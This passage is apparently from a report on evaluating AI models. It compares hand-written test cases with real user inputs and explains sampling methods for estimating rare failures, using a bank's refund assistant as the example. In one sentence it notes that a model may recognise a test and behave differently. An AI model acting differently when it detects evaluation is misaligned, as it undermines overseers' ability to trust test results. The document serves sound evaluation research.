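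The scenarios stayed the same, so the gap comes from how information reached the model and what happened in the conversation, not from a different mix of illnesses or harder ones. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Incomplete first messages are therefore common, though their exact frequency is uncertain (the Wilson interval is 36% to 70%).

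Small differences between messages sometimes had large effects. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, in a scenario about a bleed around the brain. One had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised urgent care. The other had a "terrible headache", and the model said it might be a migraine and suggested resting in a dark room. The word "suddenly" may have made the difference, because sudden onset is a standard warning sign of such a bleed. If so, the second participant left out a fact without knowing it mattered.

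These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle incomplete messages better, so the percentages don't describe current assistants. All 2,400 responses concern only ten scenarios, so the sample is smaller than it looks. But a 26-point drop that appears in all three models is too large to blame on the choice of scenarios. The scenarios were still hand-written, doctors had made the best course of action in each one unambiguous, and participants could reread them at any time. Real patients have no text to reread, though they know their own symptoms better and have more reason to describe them carefully.

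### The same illness in a patient's words

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tried to change how a case is told without changing its facts. They took 1,000 patient descriptions from American medical exam questions and had a language model retell each one in a clinical voice, in the voice of a patient under financial and work strain, and in the voice of a patient who spoke in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions.

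Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the patient under strain and 53.1% for the third voice. The pooled drop was 9.6 points (95% interval 8.2 to 11.0), and all twelve models did worse with each patient voice than with the clinical one. In one case, the clinical version states that the patient has no hallucinations, and eight of eleven models chose the right form of dementia. In the third voice, the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight of the eleven chose a different dementia whose typical symptoms include visual hallucinations.

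Lost facts could have produced the same drop, so the researchers had a separate model list every fact in the original and look for each one in the retelling. They regenerated any retelling that failed. Three physicians also read all the retellings of 100 questions and found no missing or altered facts. If those questions are independent and the physicians overlooked nothing, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of questions with a lost fact, which is too low to explain most of the drop.

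Facts could still be harder to find in the patients' accounts. Only about half give an age in figures, while the others give it in words or leave the model to infer it. Where both patients' accounts gave a figure, the drop was 8.5 points, so this difficulty explains only a small part of the overall drop.

The retellings also added material. The patients' accounts averaged 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical ones, and most included a new medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The amount of added detail didn't predict the size of the drop. But in 84 retellings, the generating model happened to append the entire original description to the patient's story, and accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice (interval 3.2 to 10.6). Nothing was missing from these retellings, so the extra narrative itself seems to have lowered accuracy. A customer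 who mentions a sister's order could cause similar errors.

Singh and colleagues don't attribute the whole drop to voice. They generated the patients' accounts at a higher temperature than the clinical ones, which could have made them odder in ways nobody measured. A model also wrote the patients' accounts, so their voices may differ from those of real patients. The test didn't include the largest models available in 2026.

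Rewriting the patient's account as a clinical description before answering worked fairly well. It reduced the average drop from 9.8 to 4.7 points in the eleven models that tried it. Telling models to ignore the patient's way of speaking helped much less. But 34% of the rewritten accounts included a numerical age the patient hadn't given. A bank that rewrote its customers' messages this way might introduce an invented delivery date.

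### Shorter requests for the same repair

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), a study of programming, separates missing facts from informal wording more clearly. It compared 718 requests that programmers had sent to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from two versions of SWE-Bench, whose makers selected them from problem reports on real software. In 88% of the programmers' requests, the programmer stated the problem and added little or nothing else. Only 7% of SWE-Bench's descriptions were that sparse.

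The researchers then rewrote 381 of the benchmark's tasks to match the real requests in content and style, without changing the underlying repair or the tests that check it. All seven models solved fewer of the rewritten tasks, and the average share solved fell from 46.8% to 40.4%.

To find the cause, they gave four of the models versions that differed in one respect at a time. Casual wording with all the facts intact made no difference on average for bug fixes and lowered scores by 1.8 points for requests for new features, and none of the individual changes was statistically significant. Removing the steps that reproduce a bug, the details of the user's system and other background lowered scores by 1.8 points altogether. Removing the statement of what the software should do instead lowered them by another 8.0 points, a drop that was significant for all four models. Programmers rarely include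 that statement, perhaps because it seems obvious to them.

These results suggest that the bank's staff should worry more about customers leaving out facts than about their spelling. Differences between the studies may explain why rewriting cases in a patient's voice had a large effect. Kim and colleagues kept error messages and code unchanged, while the simulated patients turned symptoms into metaphors and surrounded them with a long story. The medical models were also generally smaller. Casual language may do little harm as long as the important terms stay recognisable.

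The 6.4-point drop could be too large or too small as an estimate for coding agents in general. The 381 tasks were those whose descriptions contained every kind of information the researchers wanted to vary, so more could be removed from them than from most. The agents also couldn't ask questions. When a request doesn't state the desired behaviour, an agent might make a sensible choice that a real user might accept but the original tests reject. But the drop could also be too small, because the rewritten requests still describe tasks that the benchmark's makers had judged suitable for testing.

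### Simulated customers and real people

Customer service is closer to the bank's situation. In τ-bench, the set of simulated shop and airline conversations, a language model plays the customer from written instructions. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 sets of instructions to 451 people and had them talk to the same service agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

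The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give a name, an email address and an order number at once, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of the messages people wrote. It was also polite about three times as often as people were.

The 14-point gap is the largest among 31 simulators, so a typical gap would be smaller. The scoring may also have counted some good conversations with people as failures. τ-bench checks whether the shop's or airline's records end up in exactly the expected state, so a person who solved the problem in a different way would lower the agent's score even if the agent served them well. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check.

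Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can overstate or understate an agent's success with real people. They ran each τ-bench shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each level of success, from none of five to all five. People from four countries then played the customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with simulated customers had been 60%, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where that rate had been zero.

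Some of that second result comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so if tasks are chosen because the agent failed them five times, it should do better on them in another try, whoever plays the customer. But real people can also help an agent, for instance by noticing a mistake. Bean and colleagues saw participants steer a model away from its errors.

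Each level had the same number of tasks, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The rate with American participants was somewhat lower, at 45.2%, but it was 50.6% for white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated result was therefore about right on average for the first group and almost 11 points too high for the second. A bank that asks only whether its written disputes are easier than real ones could miss such a difference between groups.

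Zhou and colleagues told a model simulating a customer to imitate habits they had observed in people, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Staff who add typing errors to the disputes they write might likewise make them look more realistic without making them as hard as real ones.

### Cases written to defeat a model

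Hand-written cases can also be harder than real ones. An expert looking for the assistant's limits will choose disputes at the edge of a rule, such as a claim made on the last permitted day, or combine two exceptions that seldom occur together. OpenAI similarly chose difficult prompts from real conversations by selecting ones on which earlier models had misbehaved. The headache simulation also made its cases harder by giving models only eight clinical features and no way to ask for more.

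A hand-written case can be harder than a real one in some ways and easier in others. The trickiest dispute the staff write might involve three interacting rules but still state every date and amount in order. The assistant would then have a harder decision than usual but less work finding out what happened, so it isn't clear whether it would do better on that case or on a real one.

Even if hard cases make the score a poor forecast, they might still rank two assistants correctly, depending on how the staff chose them. Suppose assistants A and B are each wrong on 3% of disputes and share half of their failures. The staff try 1,000 new disputes on A, keep the 30 it gets wrong, and add 270 of those it gets right. A scores 90% on this set. B fails 15 of the 30 and about four of the 270, so it scores 93.6%. B looks better than A, though the two are equally good, because the staff searched only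 for A's weaknesses. This bias wouldn't arise if the staff had chosen cases for being near the edge of a rule, without trying them on either assistant.

Rankings changed fairly little in the programming study. When the requests became realistic, 19 of the 21 pairs among the seven models stayed in the same order. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, overtaking two models that had led it by no more than a point. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points relative to one of them, Qwen3.7 Plus, but the averages in their results imply a shift of only 1.5. The realistic requests therefore give little reason to distrust a ten-point lead. They give good reason to distrust a one-point lead, though sampling error alone would have made that doubtful.

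The medical conversations are less reassuring. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often of the models when it had the full scenario, and most often in conversation with people. Its lead in conversation was within the margin of error, but there were too few models and scenarios to show that the original order held. Rankings seem most likely to hold when realistic cases require the same skill as the written ones, only with less information. If realistic cases require another skill, such as asking good questions, the model that did best on the written cases may lack it.

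A tester can check this by comparing the same tools on hand-written and real questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) does this with 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, and repeats the analysis on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The reviewers compare two answers at a time without knowing which tool wrote which. Such comparisons can show whether a ranking holds for real questions, but not how far each tool's accuracy falls, because the better of two answers may still be wrong.

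### How far the direction can be predicted

All five studies that compared a tidier test with a more realistic one found lower average scores on the realistic one. The last two columns below apply each result to the bank's 97%. One column subtracts the same number of points, and the other multiplies the failure rate by the same factor.

| Comparison | Tidier test | More realistic test | Bank's accuracy, same points lost | Bank's accuracy, same growth in failures |
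|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, model's suggestions | 94.9% | 68.6% | 70.7% | 81.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, largest gap | 77.8% | 63.6% | 82.8% | 95.1% |
| Singh and colleagues | 63.5% | 53.9% | 87.4% | 96.2% |
| Kim and colleagues | 46.8% | 40.4% | 90.6% | 96.6% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, American participants | 50.0% | 45.2% | 92.2% | 96.7% |

The forecasts of the bank's accuracy range from 71% to 97%, so these studies don't establish how much accuracy it will lose. Nobody knows whether the drop in percentage points or the growth in failures carries over better from one task to another. The medical conversations are the only comparison that started from a score near the bank's, and they had by far the largest drop. This shows that a model can score well when given complete facts and still do much worse in conversation. But the medical comparison used older models, and people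 had to describe symptoms they didn't understand. A customer's account record also supplies some of the facts that a patient would have to remember.

The direction of the difference is more predictable than its size, but the agreement among all five results is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers mostly run such comparisons when they expect a drop. All five also used the same tasks in both tests and changed only how the model received the information. None compared a random sample of real cases with independently written cases of the same type, so they provide little evidence about whether test writers also choose simpler problems.

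How the bank's staff wrote the cases is therefore a better guide to their difficulty than any average across studies. If they started from the rules, stated every relevant fact and left out whatever didn't matter, the bank should expect the assistant to do worse on real disputes of the same type. If they kept disputes because the assistant had got them wrong, the bank should expect that assistant to do better in real use than on those cases. Many sets contain both kinds, and then the bank can only guess whether real disputes will be harder or easier until someone tries real messages. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently, though this probably matters little for refund verdicts.

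The bank could measure part of the gap with 100 disputes from last year whose correct verdicts it knows. Staff would use the complete file to rewrite each one in the style of their test cases, and the assistant would answer both versions. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of the disputes wrong in the original version but right in the rewritten one, and never the reverse. The bank would then have a 94% chance of seeing at least six such disputes, enough for significance in McNemar's test. If the assistant is allowed to ask questions in real use, someone who knows the file should answer them during the test, or the original messages will look harder than they are.

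## Estimating rare failures with targeted sampling

A random test needs about 3,000 disputes without a serious error to rule out one that occurs once in 1,000 uses, because the assistant handles nearly all randomly chosen cases well. If the bank suspects which kinds of cases cause failures, it can test more of them. The raw failure rate will then be too high, so the bank has to correct for how it chose the cases. Stratified sampling and importance sampling both do this with weights. With extrapolation from the tail, the bank instead tests a modest number of cases, measures how close the assistant comes to failing in each, and forecasts the worst result among many more.

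### Testing each type separately

Suppose disputes about stolen accounts make up 1% of real use. The bank draws 150 of them at random from its records, along with 150 disputes of all other types. This is stratified sampling. To estimate the overall failure rate, the bank again weights each group by its share of real use:

overall rate = 0.01 × rate on stolen accounts + 0.99 × rate on the rest.

If the assistant fails on 30 of the stolen-account disputes and on none of the others, its raw failure rate is 10%, but the weighted estimate is 0.2%.

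If type h has share W_h, failure rate p_h and n_h test cases, the standard error of the weighted estimate is

√(Σ W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h).

The table gives this standard error, in percentage points, for two assistants. Both fail on 20% of stolen-account disputes, but their failure rates differ on the rest.

| How the bank divides 300 cases | Fails on 0.01% of the rest | Fails on 0.5% of the rest |
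|---|---|---|
| No division, 300 random cases | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| In proportion to real use, 3 and 297 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Equally, 150 and 150 | 0.087 | 0.57 |
| Best possible split | 0.080 (86 and 214) | 0.43 (16 and 284) |

For the first assistant, an equal split cuts the standard error to a third, because stolen accounts cause nearly all of its failures and a random sample would contain only about three of them. For the second, the other disputes cause 71% of the failures, so halving the number of those cases raises the standard error more than the extra stolen accounts lower it. The equal split could still be the better choice, because the bank may care most about the failure rate on stolen accounts. The equal split measures that rate with a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with about 23 points from three cases.

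*Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves that a proportional split is never less precise than a random sample, because it removes chance variation in the number of cases of each type. The best split makes n_h proportional to W_h√(p_h(1 − p_h)), but calculating it requires the failure rates p_h, which the bank is trying to find. *ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, gets around this by first running 5% of the questions of each type to see how much the results vary. When failures are rare, such a pilot will often contain none for a given type, and the formula will then assign that type no more cases, so the bank should set a minimum for every type.

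The threefold gain is real, but the bank can't confirm it from the test. An assistant that fails on 0.01% of the other disputes would pass all 150 in the test 98.5% of the time, and one that fails on 0.5% would pass them all 47% of the time. If all 150 pass, the upper bound for those disputes is 2.0% by the zero-failure formula, so the overall rate could be as high as about 2.2%. With 300 random cases and no failures, the upper bound on the overall rate would be 1.0%. To claim the smaller error, the bank needs some other reason to believe that the assistant almost never fails on the other disputes.

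The estimate also depends on the 1% figure for stolen-account disputes as a share of all records. If the bank found three such disputes in 300 random records, the Wilson interval for their share would run from 0.3% to 2.9%, and they could contribute between 0.07 and 0.58 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Sorting 10,000 records by type would narrow the interval for the share to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

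*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) draws a small test set from a large set of simulated bank transfers, of which 0.12% are money laundering. It keeps all 1,251 illicit transfers and samples 2,502 of about a million legitimate ones, taking more of those that look suspicious to simpler detection programs. It then weights each selected transfer by the inverse of its known chance of selection. Without weights, a program that flags every transfer is right a third of the time on the selected set, but only 0.123% of the time on the full set. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the flags with the share of illicit transfers caught, is 50% on the selected set and 0.246% on the full set. Weighting the results from the selected set recovers the full-set figures.

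Seven open language models barely outperformed flagging everything, with weighted F1 scores between 0.230% and 0.253%. These scores are weak evidence about the models' ability because the prompts never identified which transfer to judge.

Nitarach and colleagues also checked the sampling on detection programs that hadn't guided the selection. The typical error in F1 was at most 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points when they chose the legitimate transfers at random. The 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide on average, because each sampled legitimate transfer outside the most suspicious group stands for more than 400 others, and one unexpected false alarm could change the result greatly. The estimates were therefore much more accurate than a tester could have proved from the sample alone.

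### Why reweighting works

Stratified sampling requires the bank to identify the risky types of input beforehand. Importance sampling applies the same correction to individual inputs, so the tester can make some inputs more likely to be selected without sorting them all into types.

Let P(z) be the probability that input z arrives in real use, and Q(z) the probability that the tester picks it. Let f(z) be 1 if the assistant fails on z and 0 if it doesn't. After drawing N inputs from Q, the tester estimates the failure rate as

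(1/N) Σ f(zᵢ) P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ).

A failure on an input that the tester picks 20 times too often counts only a twentieth as much. To see why this removes the bias, take the average contribution of one draw. Each input z comes up with probability Q(z) and contributes f(z)P(z)/Q(z), so the average is

Σ Q(z) × f(z)P(z)/Q(z) = Σ P(z)f(z),

which is the failure rate in real use. Q cancels out, provided that the tester has some chance of picking every input on which the assistant could fail.

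The choice of Q affects only the precision of the estimate. The ideal Q would draw only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs under P. If μ is the true failure rate, this means Q(z) = P(z)f(z)/μ, so every draw would contribute exactly μ and one draw would be enough. A tester can't use this Q, because it requires knowing both μ and every failure, but can try to approximate it.

### The cross-entropy method

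Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, search for such a Q automatically. (They are a different team from the Kim and colleagues who rewrote programming requests.) Their inputs are school arithmetic problems with blanks for names and numbers. In one, a person juggles some balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. Each of the nine templates has about 100,000 versions, and a formula gives the right answer to every version. The method, called the cross-entropy method, works as follows:

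1. Start with a Q that gives every value of every blank the same chance.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q and run the model on them.
3. Keep the problems that the model got wrong. If there are none, leave Q alone and draw another batch.
4. For each blank, calculate what share of the failures had each value, weighting every failure by P/Q. Without the weights, a value would look dangerous merely because the previous rounds had drawn it often.
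5. Move Q a tenth of the way towards these shares, so that a few chance failures can't take it over.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds.
7. Mix the final Q with the original distribution P, giving P a share λ of between 10% and 50%. No failure can then have a weight above 1/λ.
8. Draw problems from this mixture and calculate the weighted failure rate with a 99% confidence interval.

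The method treats the blanks as independent, so it can learn that a certain fraction causes failures but can't detect two values that cause failures only when they appear together.

Targeted sampling works well when a few values cause most of the failures, which happened surprisingly often. For OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, run at low reasoning effort, 82% of the failures on the juggling problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model correctly found that there were 84 golf balls, then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. A single value also accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's failures on a problem about sugar and water, and 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about fruit fields. The blank for blue balls has 31 possible values, so the starting Q picks 2/7 about 3% of the time. If 82% of the weighted failures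 contain 2/7 in every round, the final mixture will pick it about half the time.

### How much the search saves

Targeted sampling helped most for Gemini on the fruit problem, where random sampling would have needed 156 times as many problems to reach an equally narrow interval. But with the same settings and the largest number of votes per problem, the median saving across 17 combinations of model and template was a factor of 4.6, and one combination had no saving.

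Kim and colleagues have the model answer each problem several times and take the majority answer. This removes occasional slips and leaves the errors the model makes consistently, which are easier for the search to find. When Gemini answered each problem 4 times instead of 16, the saving on the fruit problem fell from a factor of 156 to 1.06.

On a template about the length of fish, with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen failed on 0.0614%, 2.4 times as often. A test of 300 random problems would show no failures 93% of the time for gpt-oss-20b and 83% for Qwen, so it would rarely reveal this difference. A random test would need about 52,500 problems for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

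These rates are for answers chosen by 16 votes, so they don't apply to someone who asks once. With 4 votes, Qwen's failure rate on the same template rises to 0.150%, and it would probably be higher still for single answers. The lowest rate that Kim and colleagues estimated was 0.017%, so the 99.999% accuracy in the paper's title is a goal they haven't yet measured. In nine other combinations of model and template, about 100,000 problems produced no failures, so the search had none to learn from.

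Targeted sampling still requires large tests. Estimating Qwen's failure rate to within about 1% of its value took roughly a million problems instead of 16 million. A bank that accepted an error of 10% would need about 163,000 random problems, or around 10,000 if targeted sampling reduced the number by the same factor. That is too many to write by hand, but a program could fill in the dates, amounts and shops in the bank's 30 templates and apply the refund rules to get the right verdicts. The bank would also have to change P to match how often those values occur in real use, because Kim and colleagues' failure rates are for arithmetic problems in which every value is equally likely.

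### When the search finds only some of the faults

Suppose two unrelated faults each affect one dispute in 2,000 and always cause a wrong verdict, so the true failure rate is 0.1%. The search finds only one of them. The final mixture then draws 90% of its disputes from those with that fault and the other 10% from real use.

In 98.5% of tests with 300 draws, no dispute with the other, undiscovered fault comes up. The estimate is then about 0.05%, half the true rate, with a 95% interval of only 0.048% to 0.052%. In the remaining tests, a single dispute with that fault has a weight of ten and pushes the estimate above 3%. The average over many tests equals the true rate, as the formula guarantees, but almost every individual test gives a narrow interval that excludes the true rate.

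*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), a study of safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, proves a similar general result. If importance sampling misses an important group of failures, the estimate is systematically too low, and its apparent error will probably be small enough to hide the problem. The bank should therefore run the search several times from different starting points and keep a good share of ordinary random cases in the test, though neither precaution guarantees that the search has found every fault.

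The opposite problem is finding no failures at all. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a remedy, counting near misses as failures at first and tightening the standard as the search improves. This suits aircraft, where the distance between two planes shows how close they came to colliding. It is harder to apply to refund verdicts, which are either right or wrong and so have no obvious near misses.

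Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a similar approach for faults that vary by degree, such as answers that run on far too long. They find the prompts with the longest answers, search near those for prompts with longer ones, and continue until the answers reach the length that counts as a failure. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of the failure, so three steps with a one-in-ten chance each would give a probability of one in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 model runs and no access to a model's inner workings. But a formula generates the prompts from random numbers, and they say readers should not take the results "as estimates of deployment prevalence".

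### Rare answers to a single question

A rare failure can also be an occasional bad answer to a common question. The tester can then keep the question fixed and apply importance sampling to the answers.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a model gives harmful answers to 313 requests it should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, choosing words at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. To avoid generating so many answers, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the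 altered one. The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They also found that such an estimate may apply only to one wording. For one request, a harmless-looking rephrasing raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A bank that measured the risk for one customer's message would learn little about the risk when other customers word the same problem differently.

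*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a way to estimate the rates of failures that further training has made rare. Its main example is a small model trained to write code that compares passwords safely. Two thousand attempts typically produce no failure before or after this training, so they can't show whether it helped. The researchers reverse the change that training made to the model's word probabilities, and keep going past the original model until failures become common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of rates measured directly, and about 1,000 checked answers were enough to estimate failure rates as low as one in 100,000.

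Both methods require word probabilities that many suppliers don't provide, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method also needs the model from before the training. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of building an altered one. (These aren't the Liu and colleagues who extended HumanEval.) The method periodically shifts effort towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end in a failure. It relies on the model's internal signals to recognise those answers, so a bank that rents its model over the internet couldn't use it either.

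### Extending the highest risks to more queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to forecast failures that a test hasn't produced. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer shows the bad behaviour. Two queries may both get good answers in a test, even though one would go wrong once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. The highest elicitation probabilities show how close the model is to failing, and they rise as the number of queries grows.

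Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which increases with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, they fit a straight line to its logarithm:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The score that one query in n exceeds has S = 1/n, so solving for it gives

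ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a,

and the corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). (The paper prints a minus sign in front of b, which doesn't follow from its own previous line.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of S is then close to a straight line at high scores.

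For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. The base-10 logarithm of the probability goes from −3 to −2, so its magnitude shrinks by a third. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast probability for the worst query is 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

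In the main tests, a language model generated 100,000 queries seeking each of 19 kinds of dangerous technical information. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

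The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by more than three on average. In most of these misses, the forecast and the actual probability were probably both tiny, since the average error in the probabilities themselves was below two percentage points.

Most of the tests also measured the probability of one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for telltale keywords. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only 1.5, and they were right 75% of the time about whether any query's probability would exceed one half.

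The bank could run each of its 300 disputes 100 times and fit a line to the ten highest failure rates. This would require 30,000 answers but no new test cases. The bank couldn't fit the line if fewer than ten disputes ever failed, and a dispute with a 0.1% failure rate would produce no errors in 100 runs 90% of the time.

### When the line is too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when these forecasts go wrong. They depend on the scores continuing along a straight line beyond the test, and on the test including the kinds of query that will score highest in real use. If a dangerous kind would appear among 100,000 queries but is too rare to appear among 300, the line describes only the other kinds and the forecast will probably be too low.

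They tested the method on real chatbot prompts that had been marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst result among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' result that only 34% of forecasts were too low. A possible explanation is that they generated all the queries for each topic by giving the same model the same instruction, so the queries were probably much more alike than prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum also show that chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high, which would explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low when no important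 kind of query was missing. Real customers' queries are more like the chatbot users' prompts than like queries from a single model, so the bank should expect its forecasts to be too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But the training requires scores for many queries, including the rare dangerous ones, so evaluators still have to find those.

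### Cases that nobody has described

Suppose the staff have overlooked disputes about payments made after an account holder's death, which make up one in 1,000. In the stratified test, these disputes belong to "the rest", and a random sample of 150 records from that group would include none of them 86% of the time. The bank can't add more cases of this type, because it would first have to know that the type exists and what share of real use it makes up.

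Importance sampling requires that every possible failure have some chance of being picked. If no template has a blank for whether the account holder is alive, disputes involving a dead account holder will never be picked, however many dates and amounts the search tries. Neither the estimate nor its interval will show this gap.

The extrapolation covers more cases than the test contains, but it assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. If staff write the disputes, the line forecasts the worst result among many more disputes written by the same staff. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial with real users. Even then, disputes about ordinary payments provide little information about how the assistant would handle a payment made after a death.

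A new type of dispute can enter the test only from a source independent of the bank's description of its disputes, such as the bank's old correspondence. Williams and colleagues say that when real conversations are replayed, coverage becomes largely a matter of replaying enough of them and noticing the failures. A random sample of a thousand records would have a 63% chance of including at least one payment made after a death. Once someone notices such a payment, the staff can search the records for others, estimate how common they are and give them their own group in the next test.

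## How to state what a few hundred cases support

The people deciding whether to launch the assistant want to know what the bank's 300 cases show. Suppose the staff wrote ten variants of each of 30 templates, a second expert confirmed the answer key, and the nine failures came from five of the templates. What the bank can say depends on which of the six claims it wants to make.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the 300 cases support |
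|---|---|---|
| It can fail, or can succeed | One case with a correct answer key | It can get these nine disputes wrong |
| It scored 97% on these cases | A correct key for every case | 291 of 300 right in one run |
| It would score about 97% on similar cases | Also enough cases, and a correction for related ones | About 93% to 99% |
| It is right 97% of the time in real use | Also a random sample of real use, or a measured link to it | No figure yet |
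| It almost never fails badly | Thousands of relevant cases, or strong outside knowledge | No serious error seen, which is weak evidence |
| It is better than another model | Both models' results on each of the same cases | A verdict only if the gap is about four points or more |

Hand-written cases are most useful when they expose a fault. If the staff write ten disputes about joint accounts and the assistant gets eight wrong, the Wilson interval for its failure rate is 49% to 94%. So ten cases are enough to show that it fails on about half or more of joint-account disputes like these. How many customers this affects also depends on how often such disputes arise.

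Small sets can also catch an old fault that comes back. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, a guide to testing coding agents automatically, advises teams to collect 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, rerun them whenever someone changes the agent's instructions, and use the results to decide whether to accept the change. If a change breaks one in ten of the things an agent used to do, 50 independent tasks will reveal it 99.5% of the time, but only 39% of the time if it breaks one in 100.

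The bank can't look up a standard correction for turning its test score into an estimate of accuracy in real use. According to NIST, how well tests before deployment predict performance and risk afterwards is an open research question. The bank has to gather its own evidence of how its test score relates to accuracy in real use, for instance by running the assistant on a random sample of last year's disputes.

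### Sample sizes for a clean result

Kaur sets out what a developer can claim after a test with no failures, given the failure rate that a dangerous model would have. The table gives the number of independent cases needed for each claim. For claims about the odds that the model is dangerous, an acceptable model is one that fails half as often as a dangerous one.

| Claim after a clean result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
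|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has a 95% upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds of danger are at most half what they were | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of danger are at most a tenth of what they were | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds of danger are at most a hundredth of what they were | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

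The bank's 300 clean cases support the third claim in the first column, which needs 299. For the other columns, they give only an upper bound on the error rate. Any number of cases gives such a bound, but it may be too high to be useful. The bank's bound of about 1% is too high for someone worried about one error in 10,000, a rate a hundred times lower.

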